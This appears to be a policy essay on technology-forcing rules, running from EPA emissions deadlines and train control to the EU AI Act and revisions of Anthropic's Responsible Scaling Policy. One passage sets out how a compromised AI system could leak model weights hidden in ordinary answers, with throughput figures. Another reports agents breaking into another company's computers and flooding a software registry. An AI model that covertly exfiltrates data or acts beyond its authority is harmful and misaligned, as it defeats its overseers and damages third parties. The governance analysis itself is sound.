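Eight years later EPA won a similar argument. It had limited soot from diesel cars to 0.60 grams per mile starting in 1982 and 0.20 starting in 1985. Meeting the second limit depended on the trap-oxidiser, a filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off. The best one reported to EPA had lasted 12,800 miles on gentle roads, about a quarter of the distance required, and caught roughly 55% of the soot.

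In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), the D.C. Circuit set out what an agency must do when it predicts a technology that nobody has perfected. The agency must answer any theoretical objections to the method, identify the main steps that remain, and give plausible reasons why the industry can complete each step in time. It does not have to solve every engineering problem itself.

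EPA met this test. Nobody disputed that a trap could work in principle. The agency and General Motors agreed on the remaining problems, which were a durable filter, a way to burn the soot, and automatic control of the burning. Researchers had made rapid progress in the previous 18 months, and General Motors had itself said that production for 1985 was possible. EPA had also been cautious about the date. It first proposed 1983, then decided that 1984 was more likely, and finally chose 1985 to allow a year for error.

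The main difference from the 1973 case was that companies had two years or more to develop the trap before they had to prepare for production. EPA could therefore relax the limit during that period without punishing companies that had acted early. It could also adjust the limit slightly if the traps lasted but caught less soot than hoped.

The forecast was still too optimistic, and EPA later moved the 0.20 limit to 1987. The court had decided only that the agency's reasoning was good enough to justify a rule. Anyone who sets such a deadline should expect some reasonable forecasts to be wrong and plan for it.

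### Applying the tests to stolen model weights

Suppose an American agency, under a law like the Clean Air Act, wants to require every frontier developer to protect its model weights against the most capable states (SL5) starting in January 2031. The methods for doing this are only at about readiness level 3. The agency would have to make the following case.

| What the agency must show | Evidence in the car cases | Evidence for SL5 |
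|---|---|---|
| Real test results, and reasons for any departure from them | 500 cars in 1972, of which one met the limits | No public test of a full system against an attacker of this kind |
| A sound method of forecasting, with its margin of error | Missing in 1972 | Nobody has enough data to calculate one |
| Answers to theoretical objections | None stood against the soot trap | Answers to customers may carry stolen data out |
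| The main steps left | Filter, burning, control | Secure hardware, limits on outgoing data, isolated networks, a realistic attack |
| Reasons to expect each step in time | 18 months of fast progress and the industry's own forecast | A draft standard and a list of research needs |
| The cost of being wrong, and time to correct it | Several years before production in the 1981 case | Depends on whether data centres can be altered after they are built |

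A limit on outgoing data can't stop a spy who has altered a company's AI system to hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers, unless the limit also stops the company from serving its customers. Suppose the model gives 100 million answers a day, each 2,000 characters long. That is about 200 gigabytes of text a day, so every five days the company sends out as much data as a one-terabyte model contains.

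The agency could give a partial answer. If the spy can use only 1% of the text without being noticed, the theft takes 500 days, and by then the company will probably have a better model. The company could also recompute a sample of answers on a separate machine and look for differences. These ideas are reasonable, but someone would have to test them against experts at hiding data.

On this evidence the forecast would fail, mainly because the agency could not explain why secure hardware should be ready by 2031 rather than 2036. A more modest rule might survive, such as one requiring the largest developers to build a prototype by 2029 and let an independent team attack it. The results would give the agency the data it needs to set a date for the full requirement.

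### Positive train control

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train whose driver had been texting ran through a red signal at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Five weeks later a federal law gave railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on tens of thousands of miles of track, mainly lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals. The system has to stop a train automatically before it hits another train, takes a curve too fast, enters a section where people are working, or runs through a switch in the wrong position.

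Most of the parts existed, and Amtrak already used a version of the system on some of its fast lines in the north-east. But the law required different railways' systems to work together, because American locomotives often run on other companies' tracks. Nobody had done this on a national scale. Engineers had to write new software, map the tracks, equip thousands of locomotives and find radio frequencies. The work also stalled for months while the federal communications regulator decided how to review thousands of new radio masts for their effect on historic and tribal sites.

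The Federal Railroad Administration warned Congress in 2012 that most railways would miss the deadline. By the autumn of 2015 the railways were threatening to stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on the affected lines in January, when running trains without the system would become illegal. Congress gave way in October, two months before the deadline, and moved it to the end of 2018. It allowed up to two more years for railways that had met certain conditions, such as installing all the equipment and obtaining the radio frequencies.

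Congress designed the second deadline better. Each railway had to submit a new plan with yearly targets and report its progress, and the regulator could fine it for missing a target. A fine for being late with 200 locomotives was a more believable threat than halting commuter trains in Chicago, which few people expected the government to do. On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 route miles that required it.

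Railways met the law's requirement five years late. In December 2017, two years after the original deadline, an Amtrak train took a 30 mph curve at nearly 80 mph at DuPont, in Washington state, and derailed, killing three passengers. Accident investigators found that positive train control, which was not yet in operation on that line, would have prevented the derailment.

The case is encouraging for methods whose parts already work separately, but it is much weaker evidence about methods that need a discovery, because engineers already knew that a computer could stop a train.

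### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect a likely collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make it standard on nearly all the new cars they sold in the United States by September 2022. They largely kept the promise, but it was easy to keep because a system could qualify by cutting a car's speed by 10 mph in a test at 25 mph.

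In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, set a much higher standard for almost all new cars and light trucks, starting in September 2029. These vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. A car at 62 mph carries about six times as much energy as one at 25 mph, and its sensors have to recognise the danger from much farther away. The regulator expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

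The carmakers' main trade group called the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, and noted that only one car in the regulator's own tests had met the stopping requirements. The regulator was still in a stronger position than EPA had been in 1972, because one ordinary car on sale already met those requirements and the industry had five more years to comply, which was longer than the regulator had first proposed. But one car's result doesn't show that a heavy pickup truck can do the same, or that a more sensitive system won't brake for no reason on a motorway.

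The trade group asked for changes, and the regulator refused most of them in November 2024. In January 2025 the group asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the rule, so carmakers had to plan for the 2029 deadline without knowing whether it would change.

This uncertainty discourages the investment that a deadline is supposed to produce. In May 2026, EPA (2026) proposed delaying new car emission limits by two years, to the 2029 models, and called the existing timetable unattainable. A day earlier, *Coming Soon* (2026), by the environmental group EDF, had argued that about a quarter of car lines already tested below the new limit for light vehicles. Both could be right if the leading companies are ready and the slowest are not. A delay would then hurt the companies that prepared, as the judges feared it would hurt Ford.

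### Europe's dates for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems with "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers or controlling safety parts in lifts. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The law leaves the practical details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply.

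The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems such as hiring tools, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and no draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when the one on quality management did. The two bodies then adopted special measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

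In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties apply a set time after it confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available. Providers of hiring tools and similar systems would have six months, and providers of AI in products would have twelve. Without that confirmation, the duties would apply on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The law the EU adopted, in force since July 2026, drops the confirmation step and keeps those two dates as fixed deadlines.

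A fixed date lets companies plan budgets and hiring, and lets firms that sell testing services know when customers will need them. It also prevents anyone from postponing the duties by working slowly. This matters because many of the experts who write the standards come from companies that will have to comply. If the duties had been set to start only once the standards were finished, each month spent arguing over a draft would have delayed them by a month.

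The argument for a trigger is that companies can't prepare to meet a requirement nobody has described. A small firm that sells software for sorting job applications might guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, spend heavily on it, and find that the standard requires something else. Large companies can afford lawyers to make better guesses. A trigger also avoids the need for a last-minute extension like the one American railways obtained, because the date adjusts automatically.

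In 1970 the Clean Air Act set an emissions limit that carmakers had no method of meeting, and it required EPA to publish the test within six months. Providers of high-risk AI often have methods of some kind but lack an agreed measure of success. A fixed deadline is well suited to forcing a method, because the companies that face the penalty can invent one. It does much less to produce a measure that other people have to write. Whoever sets the requirement could first commit to publishing the test by a certain date, then start the companies' deadline from publication. A final date, as in the Commission's proposal, would prevent indefinite delay.

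The EU's fixed dates are defensible because they give companies substantial extra time, 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. But they leave little margin. If the standards appear at the end of 2026, providers of hiring tools will have about 11 months to apply them. Each standard also has to pass the Commission's checks and appear in the EU's official journal before it gives anyone legal protection. If this takes until late 2027, companies will ask for another delay, with the last one as a precedent.

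### What made forcing work, and what frontier AI lacks

The car and railway rules set targets that outsiders could check. A laboratory can measure grams of carbon monoxide, and an inspector can count miles of track. Some AI safeguards are nearly as easy to check, such as a monitor, which can be tested for its false alarm rate. There is no agreed measure of concealed deception, so a deadline would mostly produce arguments about whether companies had met it.

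Even a duty to report incidents can be hard to define. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents", but that lawmakers wrote the definition for systems with a specific use. The definition includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so it was unclear whether the law required a report when OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches count, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face, but not an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a software registry with packages.

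The problem also stayed the same in the older cases. A gram of carbon monoxide was as harmful in 1981 as in 1970, so late compliance still solved the original problem. AI safeguards have to keep up with new models, so the legal duty may have to depend on a model's abilities as well as on a fixed date.

Technology forcing is also easier when there are several ways to meet the target and someone outside the regulated companies can profit from finding one. Engelhard wanted to sell catalytic converters and Volvo wanted to sell cars, so both had reason to dispute the claim that the target was impossible. Frontier AI developers have several possible ways to block dangerous requests, including classifiers, monitors and removing dangerous material from the training data, and independent firms can sell some of these. There are fewer ways to detect hidden aims. Outsiders also can't add an alignment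 method to a rival's model the way Engelhard could attach a converter to a Ford, because they would need access to the weights, which companies have good security reasons to refuse. A regulator could arrange supervised access for a few qualified teams, and should probably do so before it sets a deadline. Otherwise, it will depend mainly on the companies that have to comply for information about what is feasible.

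Regulated companies may hide what they can do. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, finds that when a regulator can't commit to a standard in advance, companies consider the rules that will follow when they choose how much to innovate. An AI developer that demonstrates a better safeguard may find it compulsory the next year. The developer may welcome this if its rivals would struggle to comply, but otherwise it has a reason to keep quiet. American carmakers had an excuse to share little with one another, because a 1969 settlement of the government's conspiracy case forbade them to pool research on emission controls. *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how EPA held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to find out what the technology could do. An AI regulator could hold similar hearings every year, with the power to demand test results.

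The penalty is the hardest part to get right. Fines of $10,000 per car and a ban on trains without automatic control were so severe that almost nobody expected the government to apply them to a whole industry. A threat to halt every frontier model would be similarly hard to believe. Congress later chose a milder penalty for heavy engines. A manufacturer that misses certain limits can keep selling but pays a charge on every engine. The charge is meant to remove the manufacturer's advantage over competitors that complied, so it also protects the first company to comply. An AI regulator could charge a developer for each month that a model runs without the required safeguard, and set the charge above what the developer earns by being late. This would suit gradual harms that money can partly repair. It would work badly for a small chance of catastrophe, because a company with enough money could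 pay the charge and leave the danger in place.

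## Tying safeguards to capability levels: Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

A fixed deadline works best if somebody can forecast when people will need the safeguard. AI developers often can't, because nobody knows in which month a model will first be able to help design a weapon. An if-then commitment doesn't require that forecast, because the developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a specific capability. Anthropic has the longest record with such promises, through its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 and eight later versions.

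### How the commitment buys time

Suppose developers expect a dangerous model in two years, though it might arrive in one or in three. If a law requires the safeguard in two years and the model arrives in one, people can misuse it unhindered for a year. If the model takes three years, developers spend a year turning away legitimate requests for no benefit. An if-then commitment requires the safeguard once a model is dangerous, whenever that happens. Until then, engineers can develop an immature method without anyone having to hold back harmless models.

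This works only if the warning comes at least as far ahead as the safeguard takes to build. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to ensure this with a buffer. The company's tests had to leave a factor of six between its current models and the capability threshold, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate the buffer lasts

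ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years,

or about ten months. If AI speeds up research so much that effective compute grows 81-fold a year, which Anthropic would call double the rate of progress, the buffer lasts five months. A safeguard that takes eight months to build would be in time in the first case and three months late in the second.

In practice, Anthropic could not measure the buffer. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It then dropped the figure. The "if" half of the promise therefore also depended on an immature method.

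### Detailed levels nearby, blank ones further off

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

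Leaving the later levels undefined was reasonable in 2023, when language models did little more than chat. Anthropic also expected some of the later safeguards to be too hard for one company to implement alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them. The risk was that models would reach the later levels before Anthropic had defined them.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
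|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Detailed safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3; a pause if they are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A case-by-case argument replaces fixed tests; full assessments every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next level before building models at the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
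| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the general commitment to pause; separates the company's plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Rewrites two capability thresholds, one of them twice; adds rules on outside review |

Some of these changes are awkward because the company that wrote the rules also had to obey them. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, and the next version of the policy doubled the three-month interval between rounds, which Anthropic said had rushed the work. In May 2025, the month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into operation, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that a few employees who might steal a model made little difference to that danger. Both reasons are plausible. But the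 second change altered a requirement just as it fell due, much as the Pentagon did with the F-35's range, and an outsider can't easily tell whether such a change fixes a mistake in the policy or just makes it easier to meet.

### A reachable target and a remote one

Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, devise the first policies of this kind in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. His account of the old policy's effects inside the company is the best available evidence on how requiring an immature method affects the people who have to meet the requirement. However, he has an obvious interest in making the old version look flawed.

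Karnofsky thinks the policy worked well for the classifiers that block requests for help with weapons. Researchers prioritized them largely because of pressure from the policy. A classifier also needs much unglamorous work from people with other priorities. Engineers have to fit it into the live product and keep it cheap to run, other staff have to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks, and partners who sell the model on other platforms have to run it too. These people cooperated because there was a published goal that leadership supported. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have reached the same level of protection without such a goal, though he isn't sure that this protection deserved so much effort.

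He thinks the effect on security was mixed. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave the company's systems, and may have neglected many smaller weaknesses. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. One interpretation was achievable but not ambitious, while the other required stopping skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had.

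For ASL-4, people generally took the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect was similar. Staff could either try long-shot projects that would probably waste resources or make general improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect. They no longer felt the urgency that had driven work on the classifiers.

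The remote target also made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which would greatly harm the company and, in Karnofsky's view, do little to benefit the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the threshold or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made an unreasonable call. This part of his account is fairly credible because admitting to such pressure doesn't flatter his employer.

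Anthropic's behaviour on the nearer thresholds fits his explanation. In May 2025 it did not know whether its new model could seriously help a novice make a weapon, but it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. The company could be cautious in both cases because it knew how to do what the policy required. A false alarm meant using some extra computing power, annoying some customers or spending a few weeks writing a report. Where no safeguard exists, a false alarm means stopping unnecessarily, so the same uncertainty becomes a reason to wait for more evidence.

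Whoever sets the requirements can reduce this distortion by having someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. It would also help if crossing the threshold first triggered a requirement the developer can already meet, such as allowing outside inspection.

### The case for dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. The first was the "zone of ambiguity", in which tests can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic had expected to be able to show other companies and governments at each capability threshold that the danger had arrived, but its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to act. The second was that the American government had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. The third was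 that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

These rest on a collective-action argument. The public cares about the total risk from all developers. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

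The argument is sound under some conditions. Suppose each customer of the careful developer creates 1 unit of risk, and would create 3 units with a rival's less protected model. If the careful developer withdraws its model and a share s of its customers switch to the rival, the risk per original customer changes from 1 to 3s. The withdrawal reduces total risk if fewer than a third of them switch, and increases it if more do. So the argument depends on how easily customers can switch and how much worse the rival's safeguards are. It is weaker if the careful developer is well ahead, because no rival then has an equally dangerous model to offer. The example leaves out anything the withdrawal might do to persuade governments or slow the race.

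Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", but it removed the promise because it thought the situation likely. A company with investors and rivals has strong reasons to find this argument persuasive. The argument may still be right, but outsiders should want evidence about actual competitors before accepting it in a particular case.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses the same problem with a qualification. It recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, but adds that these measures protect society effectively only if all relevant developers take similar ones, and that DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether others do so. The framework sets out what DeepMind thinks everyone should do, but not what DeepMind will do if others refuse. Anthropic's new policy covers this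 by listing the company's own plans separately.

### Two columns for the same danger

For each capability threshold, a table in version 3.4 lists the plan Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, and its recommendations for the whole industry. The threshold for automated research matters most, because AI that speeds up AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects to see AI double the rate of progress.

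| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Complete research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | A strong argument that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, probably with security at about SL4 |
| Misuse by customers | Get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined | A strong argument that covers even users backed by leading states |
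| Malicious insiders | Log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour | Controls that hold even against the chief executive and the engineers with the most access |
| The models' own aims | Assess behaviour systematically, using interpretability and attempts to fool the auditors | A strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals or are unlikely to act on them, allowing for AI tampering with the evidence |

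The two columns correspond more closely to A and N, the level that available methods can reach and the level that safety needs, than to a minimum threshold and an objective. They do resemble a threshold and an objective in separating what the developer expects to achieve from what it would like to achieve. But a buyer can accept a tanker that falls short of the objective and still have a good one, whereas Anthropic describes the industry column as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". By that description, a developer that falls short of the industry column has left a danger that more safeguards should have removed.

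The plan is also weaker than a minimum threshold. If Anthropic misses its plan, it has to say so, but it can still train and release models.

The plan also consists mostly of activities, while the recommendations describe outcomes, which makes the gap between the columns hard to judge. Complete logs might make it much harder for an insider to steal a model, or hardly any harder. Finishing its research projects wouldn't show how close Anthropic is to preventing a leading state from stealing the weights. Anthropic could fix this by stating how far each part of the plan should take it towards the outcome, for example that the logging should detect nine out of ten simulated thefts by employees with ordinary access.

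Writing down both the recommended and the achievable level of safeguards is still better than writing down only the achievable one. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that states whether it thinks its models have crossed each threshold and whether its safeguards meet the recommendation. If it decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models are just as risky, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and a separate trust must also approve the report. These procedures are useful, but none of them sets a level of risk at which Anthropic must not go ahead.

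The recommendations become binding in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it promises to delay until it can too. The most likely situation is probably a close race in which at least one rival has weak or unknown safeguards, in which case the policy requires no delay. Karnofsky expects these clauses to have little effect, good or bad, because companies know little about one another's safeguards.

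### Grading the roadmap

Anthropic now relies on public goals to create the pressure that the threat of a pause used to provide. Anthropic (2026) publishes these goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, each with a target date, and promises to report whether it meets them. It says the goals should be ambitious but achievable, and that it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who runs faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record.

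The company does not give scores. Its archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), records the original wording of former goals and what became of them.

| Goal | Target date | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no further goal |
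| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Study a small research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without the matching physical security |
| Prototype a check that answers come from the right model | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full |
| Outdo bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |
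| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared its results with those of people who had tried to break them for a reward between April and September 2026. Across eight test questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes took weeks or months. Anthropic did the judging itself, and the result covers only one kind of danger, but the company had chosen the comparison eight months earlier and could have lost. The result is also a warning, because an attacker with a similar system might find jailbreaks just as quickly.

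The goal on Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, went less well. Anthropic kept the document up to date and used interpretability in its assessments, but it tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models less thoroughly than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The data may have been clean or the check may have been weak, and planting bad examples in the data would help show which. The company has retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals are worth setting. That may be more honest than inventing a new target for such an immature method, but it leaves the Roadmap with no dated goal for alignment.

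The change of date for the security study shows why a company would want this flexibility. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the study's staff to a broader effort to fix weaknesses across its systems, which it thought would do more for safety. At the time it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A regulator needs this kind of information to decide when to require protection against the most capable states, and Anthropic got some of it from a goal that required only a study.

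Seven goals over eight months are weak evidence that public goals can replace a binding requirement. Some were easy, such as starting at least one project within six weeks. Anthropic also sets the goals, does the work and grades the results. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. An independent grader with access to the unredacted goals would make the record much more convincing.

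### Whether a revisable promise binds anyone

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing in advance that it would not keep its old promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. In a second post, he objects that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument that the model is safe and then judges that argument itself.

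Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He wanted companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. In his view, the aim was never to bring about a voluntary pause. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

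That impression was natural. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic itself called it a commitment in 2025. A company that reserves the right to change a promise when its competitors behave badly should state that condition next to the promise, as DeepMind does.

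Karnofsky has a better reply to the charge that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and getting it through took a year of hard work. A policy that takes a year to change constrains the people who work under it, even if no court would enforce it. He also argues that a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can force a company into expensive measures that do little for safety. People may then comply with the wording of the rule but ignore its purpose, or turn against safety rules in general. He wants critics to judge each change on its merits rather than assume that any loosening is a betrayal.

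Karnofsky wants a commitment to motivate employees, and a realistic, revisable goal may well do that better than an impossible one. Mowshowitz wants it to tell outsiders what the company will do when safety requires sacrifices. A promise can do that only if the company keeps it even when it would prefer not to. A government or rival that had planned around the promise is not helped by the company having debated internally for a year before breaking it. The evidence on motivation favours Karnofsky so far, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz is right about trust, because other developers now have less reason to believe any company's promise to stop.

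Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic actually needed to break the commitment. He decided that a last-minute change would be worse because it would teach other companies that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. This is a persuasive reason to act early, but only if the company was going to break the promise anyway. He also hopes the change will convince regulators that they can't leave safety to the companies, but they might equally conclude that even the most safety-minded company regards its own recommendations as optional. For a binding requirement, the practical solution is to let the developer propose changes and give somebody else the power to refuse them.

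### When the threshold arrived

Anthropic soon had to rewrite the new policy's definition of the automated-research threshold, in April 2026 and again in July. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted text and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. No method of measuring AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect, although most of the researchers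 involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed the threshold. Using forecasts as a trigger is sensible because it restores some of the warning that the old buffer was supposed to provide. Anthropic had conceded a week earlier that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a test result, and Zinner notes that the company's redactions kept METR from communicating some of the forecasts.

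Anthropic had not finished carrying out its plan for this threshold. In the Roadmap, it had expected to finish most of its goals by the time AI could automate research on this scale. It had completed the jailbreak system and most of the security studies, but the central logs were not due until January 2027 and the broad security improvements not until that July. Anthropic had also removed the alignment goal. If the models it has in mind are a year away, it may still be ready in time, but it does not say in the filing when it expects them.

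Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. The pause is at least a partial counterexample, but it also supports his claim that Anthropic could drop the promise to pause and still pause when it saw a reason. However, pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from training new models or using them internally, and automated research is a danger that arises inside the company before customers see the model.

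## Withholding permission until a method exists

Under Anthropic's policy, the company may train and release models unless something triggers a duty to stop. The strictest kind of requirement reverses this default by prohibiting an activity until someone has shown that it is safe, even if no method for showing this exists yet. Whoever sets such a requirement no longer has to guess when a method will mature, but has to specify, before anyone has seen the method, what finding would lift the prohibition.

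### What drug approval relies on

Until 1962, an American company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, stayed off the American market largely because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the application back as incomplete. Congress then changed the law, and companies now have to wait for the FDA's approval and show that a drug is both safe and effective.

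The company has the burden of proof but knows how to meet it. After laboratory and animal tests, it asks to try the drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to object. Phase 1 trials typically involve a few dozen volunteers, phase 2 up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 up to several thousand, some of whom receive a placebo or an existing treatment for comparison. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. If each has a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective, the chance that both do is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. The agency aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it, and the drug stays off the market if the agency misses that date.

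An approved drug can still cause harm. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the 3/n rule shows only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. The FDA accepts this uncertainty because it weighs the risks against the benefits, and it can withdraw a drug if doctors later report problems.

The system relied on agreed test methods, and by 1962 medical researchers had been running randomised trials for more than a decade. A pill is the same in the trial as in the pharmacy, and it can't detect that it is being tested. A trial that goes wrong harms a limited number of people, who agreed to take part. Perhaps none of this is true of an AI system far more capable than its testers.

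### Three exit conditions for AI

Three proposals would bar the most advanced AI until its developers can build it safely. The limits in the table are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Rule or proposal | What it bars | Who lifts the bar | On what evidence | Can anyone meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Selling a new drug | The FDA | Controlled trials | Yes, dozens of times a year |
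| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support | Perhaps, but nobody has defined either |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, or running a model at more than 10²⁰ FLOP a second | An international agency and its member states | Something like provable guarantees | Not with current methods |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | A council led by the United States and China | A record of solving alignment problems, consensus on methods, and controls on misuse | In part, using weaker models |

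In October 2025, public figures including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry called for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

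The statement is too short to set out a procedure, but a law based on it would have to specify which scientists count and how many may disagree. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task, so opinion would have to shift a long way. The wording also requires agreement that superintelligence "will be" built safely. Scientists might agree that a method works and still doubt that a particular company would use it properly.

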